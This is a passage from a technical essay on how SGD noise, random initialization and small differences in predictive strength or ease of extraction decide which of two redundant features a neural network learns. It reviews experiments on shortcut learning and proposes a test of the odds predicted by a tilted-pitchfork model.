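A closer match would be a network that already uses both features equally while the weight decay slowly rises. In the example with two partly overlapping features, the shared state becomes unstable when the decay reaches 0.156, and shape has a slight advantage throughout. Raising the decay slowly should then favour shape, for the same reason that slow passage favours the side towards which any system is tilted.

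The noise also differs in that it depends on the weights. The gradient for one weight in a chain is a feature's measured strength times the other weights in the chain. If the measured strength of colour is too high in a batch, the error therefore changes the colour weights by an amount proportional to their current size. Noise that depends on the state is called multiplicative, and Jansons and Lythe describe it as less important than constant noise for the pitchfork.

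We can calculate the effect of batch noise in the two-chain swan-and-bear network. While the weights are small, each batch gives its own estimate of s1 and s2, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two features' weights changes at a rate equal to the difference between the estimates. Only photographs on which shape and colour disagree contribute to that difference, and these are about 14% of the photographs if the features make their mistakes independently. From a starting scale of 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights take about 770 steps to grow. Over those steps, random errors in the estimates give the logarithm of the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.2 with one photograph per batch and 0.02 with a hundred.

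The random start gives the same logarithm a standard deviation of 1.57, and shape's advantage contributes 0.69. In this network, the order of the photographs therefore matters much less than the starting weights, even with the noisiest possible batches. With three weights in each chain and the same settings, the noise contributes only about 0.0025, because the tiny weights that shrink the signal in the early steps also shrink the noise. Practical networks differ from this one in many ways, and much larger learning rates would bring the noise closer to the spread from the random start.

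### Noise in deep linear networks

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, worked out the noise for linear networks of any depth that learn several modes. They treat training as a differential equation with noise whose size and direction depend on the current weights. For a mode of strength s that has reached weight u in the output, in a network of depth L, the variance of the noise per unit of time is

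D = 2(η/B) L² (s − u)² u^(4−4/L)

where η is the learning rate and B the number of examples in a batch. This assumes that the labels themselves contain no random errors. The noise is zero when the mode is at zero and zero again when the network has learned it completely. In between it has a peak, at half the final weight for two layers and at 60% for four. Corlouer and colleagues point out that one could therefore use the noise to tell when a network is about to finish learning a feature.

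In their experiments, the networks learned the modes in order of decreasing strength, as they do without noise, but more slowly. The theory did not predict the size of the slowdown well. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of their noisy equation took about 30.

They also tried constant noise of equal strength in every direction, which is closer to the σ of the tilted pitchfork. The final weight of the strongest mode was more widely scattered with constant noise than with noise that depended on the weights. Under actual stochastic gradient descent, that weight almost exactly equaled the mode's strength. When the researchers added random errors to the labels, the final weights under stochastic gradient descent scattered as well, because this noise does not vanish once the network has fitted the signal.

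The square root of D is proportional to the speed at which gradient flow would increase the mode, L u^(2−2/L)(s − u). Apart from a correction to the average speed, the noise therefore sometimes speeds up a mode's progress along its S-shaped curve and sometimes slows it. If the noise differs between modes, the weaker of two modes with nearly equal strength can finish before the stronger one.

This estimate of how often noise reverses the order of two modes assumes two layers, a starting product of 10⁻⁶ for both modes, and the default settings of Corlouer and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.005 and one example per batch. The gap between the times at which the two modes reach half strength then has a standard deviation of about 0.4 units. Corlouer and colleagues used modes with strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The average gap between the first two is 2.7 units, so noise should almost never reverse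 them. For strengths of 1 and 0.9, the average gap is 0.71 units, and the weaker mode would come first in about 3% of runs. For 1 and 0.99, the average gap is 0.065 units, and that share rises to about 43%. Corlouer and colleagues did not test modes this close, so their finding that noise leaves the order unchanged does not cover the choice between two nearly equal features.

Two of their assumptions are also most doubtful in that case. They assume that the weights are balanced, meaning that neighbouring layers share each mode equally, and aligned, meaning that each mode's input direction affects only its own output direction. In their tests on networks that started from ordinary random weights, balance improved during training, mainly because the weights grew while the imbalance stayed about the same, but it never reached the level of a network that started balanced. The unwanted effects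 of one mode on another's output were small for most of training, except for a few peaks while the network was learning a mode. The largest peak involved the two strongest modes, whose learning partly overlapped. Two nearly equal modes would overlap far more, so the assumption that each has an independent clock may fail. The theory also requires uncorrelated inputs and fresh examples at every step, but shape and colour are strongly correlated.

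Other work that Corlouer and colleagues discuss suggests that noise can affect which features a network keeps. In 2021 Scott Pesme, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien and Nicolas Flammarion showed that noise pushes networks made of separate chains towards solutions that use fewer features. In 2023 Zihan Wang and Arthur Jacot found that in deep linear networks trained with weight decay, the noise of stochastic gradient descent can take a network from a solution with more modes to one with fewer, but not back. Constant noise could move the network in either direction. With the noise of stochastic gradient descent, a network that had learned shape and colour might lose one of them late in training, and more training with the same noise would not restore it.

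## What experiments with trained networks show

Testing these odds directly requires two features with a known relative advantage and enough training runs with different seeds to count how often each feature wins. Most experiments meet only one of these requirements. Some track the effect of the random initialization in networks whose features are equally useful. Others vary how reliable a feature is, or how easy it is to detect, and report an average over a few runs.

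### Equal features, different random starts

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so on a clock with 23 hours, 20 + 5 = 2. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden ReLU units on all 529 sums of two numbers on this clock. Each unit has 23 weights for the input numbers and another 23 for the possible answers, and both lists start out random. Any list of 23 weights is a constant plus a sum of 11 waves, the slowest of which completes one cycle around the clock and the fastest 11. After training, each unit's lists followed a single wave almost exactly.

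The 11 waves are equally useful features, so δ = 0. For example, multiplying every number on the clock by 2 turns each wave into a different one but doesn't change the rule for addition.

To find out which wave wins, He and colleagues analysed units that square their input and start from small weights. Early in training, the waves in such a unit grow without affecting each other. Each starts with a size and a misalignment, which measures how far the wave in the outgoing weights is out of step with the wave in the incoming weights. A wave's growth rate is proportional to the cosine of its misalignment, so an aligned wave grows fastest, and a wave 90 degrees out does not grow until training has brought it closer to alignment. The winning wave typically started out large and nearly aligned.

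This experiment has no tilt, so it tests only the model's claim that an early lead from the random start grows until it decides the outcome. Units that square their input are in the same class as the three-weight chains, so shrinking all the starting weights by the same factor should not change which wave wins.

However, each unit settles on a wave independently, and the network as a whole uses all 11 waves. If each unit is equally likely to settle on any wave, about 47 of the 512 units carry each one, and the chance that at least one wave is missing is about 1 in 10²⁰. A network with only 11 units would lack about four waves on average, and the random seed would determine which ones.

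He and colleagues also trained a network on three quarters of the sums, with strong weight decay. While the network memorised these sums, all the waves in a unit grew at different speeds, and weight decay removed the losing waves only later. This fits the chain models, in which an early lead becomes permanent once decay outweighs the growth of the smaller weights.

Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, varied the starting weights without changing what the network computes at the start. Multiplying a ReLU unit's outgoing weight by ten and dividing its incoming weights by ten changes how fast it learns but not what it contributes to the network's initial output. A unit with a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights turns towards a feature quickly, while one with the opposite imbalance hardly turns at all. Wang measures the imbalance as the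 square of the outgoing weight minus the sum of the squares of the incoming weights, which stays constant under gradient flow. The first experiment used imbalances of +32 and −32. By Wang's equations, a unit at +32 initially turns about 65,000 times as fast as one at −32.

In that experiment, eight units began with identical contributions to the output, and the target contained a single feature. When all eight had the same imbalance, they shared the feature equally. When one had a positive imbalance and the other seven a negative one, that unit learned the feature alone and the others' contributions shrank to zero. Both networks computed the same function after training. Wang proved that the unit with the positive imbalance, which learns faster, takes over the feature if the imbalance is large enough and the units do not start too far from the feature's direction. The faster unit removes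 the error that would have driven the others, just as the shared error R in the chain models falls to zero once one chain has fitted the data.

Wang then used a target with two features, weighted 1 and 0.8, and eight units that started in different directions. Two fast units had a positive imbalance, and Wang ran 20 seeds at each of three imbalance sizes. When one fast unit started near each feature, each learned the feature it started near in all 120 runs, and picking a different pair of fast units changed which units learned the features. When both fast units started nearer the stronger feature, 49 of 60 runs ended with one on each feature. In the other 11, other units carried part of the weaker feature.

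Starting scale and starting direction therefore determined which unit learned which feature, but at least 169 of the 180 networks learned both. Because Wang kept the ratio fixed at 1 to 0.8, the experiment can't show how large an advantage the stronger feature needs to overcome an unlucky start.

### When a feature settles

Yang used sparse autoencoders to follow individual features through training. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers often treat these entries, called atoms, as candidates for the other network's features. Yang trained dictionaries of 2,048 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with three random seeds.

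For each atom, Yang took the 100 words or word fragments that activated it most and found the share that belonged to their most common part of speech. Yang calls this share the atom's purity. A random set of 100 has a purity of about 0.22. The table gives the correlation between the atoms' purity ranking at various points in training and their ranking at the end.

| Training step | Share of training completed | Correlation with final ranking |
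|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 464 | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

Atoms in the top tenth at step 1,000 finished with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth. The gain from picking atoms early is smaller than this gap suggests, since in the first seed the top tenth finished at 0.80 and the average active atom at 0.58.

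The result is evidence of early commitment, but it does not show what a predictive advantage does, because Yang did not set up two features of known strength to compete. The commitment is only partial, since the ranking at step 1,000 accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the final ranking (0.41² ≈ 0.17). In the tilted pitchfork, by contrast, a run nearly always stays on the side it is on soon after the balanced state becomes unstable. Purity also does not identify which feature an atom responds to. An atom that responded to nouns early in training and to verbs at the end could have the same purity both times.

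*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds and finds that some features reappear from run to run while others rarely do. The features that rarely reappear lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Each run seems to learn different axes within the same subspace. This resembles the ring of equal solutions in the linear network with one hidden unit.

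Yang's other experiment concerned grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get new ones right. Yang trained small transformers on modular addition and attached the clustering probe described earlier, whose balanced state loses stability in a pitchfork. The balanced state became unstable within the first 60 steps in all 15 runs of the main experiment. Averaged over three seeds, networks generalised after about 8,900 steps with the strongest weight decay (1.0) and after about 147,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1. With no weight decay, none of three networks generalised within 50,000 steps, although the probe's balanced state became unstable as early as in the others.

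Instability alone does not determine whether a visible change follows. The wait was roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23. Yang presents this relation as a description of these runs, not a prediction of the theory.

### Changing how often a cue is right

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying δ in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a faint texture over every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and they set how often the texture matched the object's class. They then tested the networks on conflict pictures, in which the object belonged to one class and the texture to another.

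The object always matches the class, so its predictive strength is 1. If the texture matches with probability p, its strength with ten classes is (p − 0.1)/0.9, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect cue. With two classes, the equivalent formula gives the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. In the table, we use these strengths to calculate δ, the object's relative advantage.

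| Texture matches the label | δ in favour of the object | Texture chosen on conflict pictures, whole network trained | Texture chosen, only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 7% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.83 | 29% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 56% | 18% |
| 75% | 0.28 | 75% | 29% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 86% |

The third column averages two architectures with three seeds each, and the last averages seven fixed representations of the pictures, most of them taken from previously trained networks, also with three seeds each. When the texture was right only half the time, the fully trained networks followed it on 56% of conflict pictures and followed the object on 15%, even though the object had a relative advantage of 0.56. Networks that trained only a last layer on top of existing features followed the texture on 18% and the object on 51%. Each feature was equally predictive for both groups,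 but the object was easier to recognise for the second group because most of the fixed representations came from networks that had already learned to recognise objects.

Park and colleagues also tested blurring a cue separately from breaking its link with the label. Networks trained on degraded pictures whose texture always matched the label still relied mainly on the texture. In a smaller task with textured digits, after training with a texture that always matched the label, a small convolutional network chose the texture on 90% of conflict pictures and a small attention network on 40%.

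Further training of these networks is relevant to hysteresis. Park and colleagues continued training the fully trained networks on pictures in which the texture was highly predictive. The networks previously trained on random textures had chosen the texture on 7% of conflict pictures. They chose it on 83% after one pass through the data, and after 48 passes every group chose it on 100%.

In the tilted pitchfork, a network with a settled preference keeps it until the tilt passes the critical value. The quick reversal could mean that these networks have no second stable state to get stuck in, or that a highly predictive texture tilts them far beyond the critical value. An experiment would have to raise the match rate in small steps and then lower it again to distinguish these explanations. Switching a network from texture back to object would be more useful for repair, but Park and colleagues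 did not test this in the experiment.

The feature a network learns first can also lose its lead while the training data stay the same. In the coloured-digit experiment in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network had to classify digits as below 5 or not, and red or green colour usually indicated the answer. The network learned colour quickly, but digit shape later became dominant. The two-chain network follows the same order when it learns both features in turn. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label.

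Noise from small batches instead weakened the reliance on colour. This agrees with the tilted pitchfork if colour is the favoured branch, because noise moves the probability of choosing that branch towards one half. The paper's own theory, which assumes that the network contains separate subnetworks for colour and shape, makes the stronger prediction that full-batch training favours the colour subnetwork and small-batch training favours the shape subnetwork. Counting the networks that prefer colour across many runs could decide between the two accounts, because symmetric noise alone should never take their share below one half.

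### Changing how easily a network can extract a cue

In the chain networks, ease of extraction can act as a multiplier on predictive strength. Making a feature's input signal A times larger also makes the average of feature times label A times larger, and this average sets how fast the feature's weights grow. In the swan-and-bear example, colour has strength 0.81 and shape 0.90, so colour grows faster once its signal is more than 1.11 times as large as shape's. When its signal is 1.5 times as large, colour leads in about 89% of two-layer runs from a starting scale of 0.001, compared with 30% when the signals are equal.

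*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a network with one subnetwork for a spurious feature and another for a core feature that is always right. The spurious one learns faster at the start if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c measure how strong the two features' signals are and α is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. For two classes, 2α − 1 is exactly the predictive strength defined for the swans and bears. By this rule, a feature that is right 90% of the time overtakes a perfect one if its signal is more than 1.25 times as strong.

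Hermann and colleagues tested the trade-off by varying both factors. For each artificial example, they drew two numbers from bell curves centred on opposite sides of zero for the two classes, so that the sign of each number predicted the label. They placed each number along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input and amplified one of them. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right between 50% and 90% of the time. They trained on 3,200 examples and averaged ten runs at each setting.

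The shortcut bias is a score that compares each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, because some reliance on a second feature is sensible when it carries extra information. The score is zero if the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best classifier does, and it can reach 1. In one setting where a network preferred the shortcut, the bias was 0.53. Passing a feature through random nonlinear layers before placing it in the input, a second way of making it harder to extract, also raised the bias towards the other feature.

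Linear networks showed little bias, and networks with ReLU or tanh units showed much more. The chain calculation is consistent with this. Amplifying a feature gives it an early lead in a linear network, but by the end of training the network can compensate with a smaller weight, so its final answers don't depend on the amplification.

In Hermann and colleagues' derivation, a very wide two-layer ReLU network relies more on the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ, where μ is the distance from zero to the centre of the feature's bell curve, in units of the curve's width. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so amplifying the second by a factor of more than 1.24 reverses the preference. For features that are right 95% and 90.5% of the time, as shape and colour are, the threshold is 1.26. The derivation simplifies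 the ReLU response and assumes very narrow bell curves. The preference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the preference than for its size.

The bias grew with depth when the shortcut was 64 times as amplified as the other feature and right 85% of the time. The formula for redundant features with separate chains predicts the opposite. At that signal ratio, the more available feature wins 99% of runs with three weights per chain and 77% with six, because the random initial weights matter more in longer chains. The two results may still be compatible, since most of Hermann and colleagues' networks had many units in each layer, and averaging over them reduces the random spread, so narrow deep networks would be a better test.

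Image networks showed the same pattern. A network that saw a coloured circle and a coloured square favoured the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide to the label. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, made the networks better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

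In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) measured the two properties separately in data sets of this kind, including coloured digits and the bird photographs. They measured availability by how closely a feature lines up with the directions a network learns fastest. The shortcut features were poorer predictors than the true labels but more available.

Their analysis of linear networks suggests that the two properties are not independent. Suppose the training examples form clusters, each with its own direction and with its centre at distance 1 from the origin. The trained network gives a cluster's direction a weight of

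π/(σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and σ² the variance within clusters. Take two classes in which 95% of the examples fit the shortcut, so that the two large clusters hold 47.5% each and the two small ones 2.5% each. If σ² = 1, the large clusters' directions get 13 times the weight of the small ones. If σ² = 0.01, they get only 1.4 times the weight. The larger clusters' directions are also learned faster. An experimenter who makes a cue match the label more often may therefore make it easier to learn as well, which complicates reading the texture experiment as a change in predictive strength alone.

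Lim and colleagues also showed that shortcuts can still dominate under spectral decoupling, the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation. So the fading gradient of the cross-entropy loss cannot be the only reason shortcuts dominate.

When one feature is much easier to learn than the other, the random seed hardly affects which one a network uses. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digit-and-vehicle pictures used only the digit. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, and a third input agrees with the label often enough to serve as a shortcut. The network's response to the shortcut eventually suppresses its response to the true rule. If the shortcut always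 agrees with the label, it dominates. Both features are then perfect predictors, so δ is zero, but they differ so much in difficulty that the symmetric model does not apply.

### What an average over seeds leaves out

If ten networks have an average shortcut bias of 0.5, all ten could have a bias near 0.5, or five could have a bias of 1 and five a bias of 0. The pitchfork predicts two groups, while a model in which preferences shift smoothly predicts one, so the average is consistent with both. Park and colleagues' networks followed the texture on 56% of conflict pictures, but that figure is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the networks split into two groups.

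There are also too few runs to measure odds. If the true chance of picking the stronger feature is 70%, the observed fraction has a standard error of 14 percentage points with ten runs and 26 with three. That is precise enough to show that a very available cue wins, but not to test a prediction about two nearly equal features.

Li and colleagues, who used bracket strings, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who used maze agents, looked at outcomes run by run. Their results support the idea that a seed can decide between two rules. But neither group varied the advantage, so the results do not show how the odds change as one rule becomes slightly better than the other.

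### An experiment that would test the formulas

None of these experiments varied δ and the starting scale together, which a test of the predicted odds requires. Such a test could use very small networks. Each network would receive two features that always agree during training, one with values ±1 and the other with values ±(1 − δ), and would have a separate chain of weights for each feature. Training would cover several values of δ and two starting scales, with two weights per chain and then with three.

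After training, the experimenter would show each network inputs on which the features disagree and record which feature its answer follows. Chains of two weights end up using both features, so for them it would be better to record which feature's weights are larger when the loss has fallen by half. Runs with δ = 0 would show whether anything else in the setup favours one feature.

For two weights and δ = 0.1, the formula predicts that the stronger feature leads in 70% of runs that start from a scale of 0.001 and 84% of runs that start from 0.000001. An experiment with about 140 runs at each scale would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. For three weights, the formula predicts 53% at any small scale, and distinguishing that from an even split would take about 1,750 runs. At δ = 0.3 the prediction rises to 61%, which would take only about 160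 runs.

The claim that the starting scale ε makes no difference for three weights is harder to confirm, because an experiment can only put an upper bound on any difference. With 1,000 runs at each of two scales, it could rule out a shift of more than about four percentage points. Three-weight chains also take time proportional to 1/ε to start growing, so scales of 0.01 and 0.001 would be more practical than one millionth.

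The experiment would then be worth repeating in ordinary ReLU networks, where one hidden unit can respond to a blend of both features. Hermann and colleagues' artificial data would suit this if both features had the same amplification and differed only in predictivity. Network width would also need to vary, since the random seed should affect the choice more in a narrow network than in a wide one. The optimizer would have to stay fixed, since *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* reports that how well small ReLU networks learned a rule depended on the optimizer and on which first-layer weights could change.

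The theory gives no exact percentages for these networks, but a plot of every run's score would still be informative. Two separate clusters whose sizes change with δ would support the imperfect pitchfork. A single cluster that moves gradually from one feature to the other would suggest that each network blends the features and that the seed affects only the proportions.
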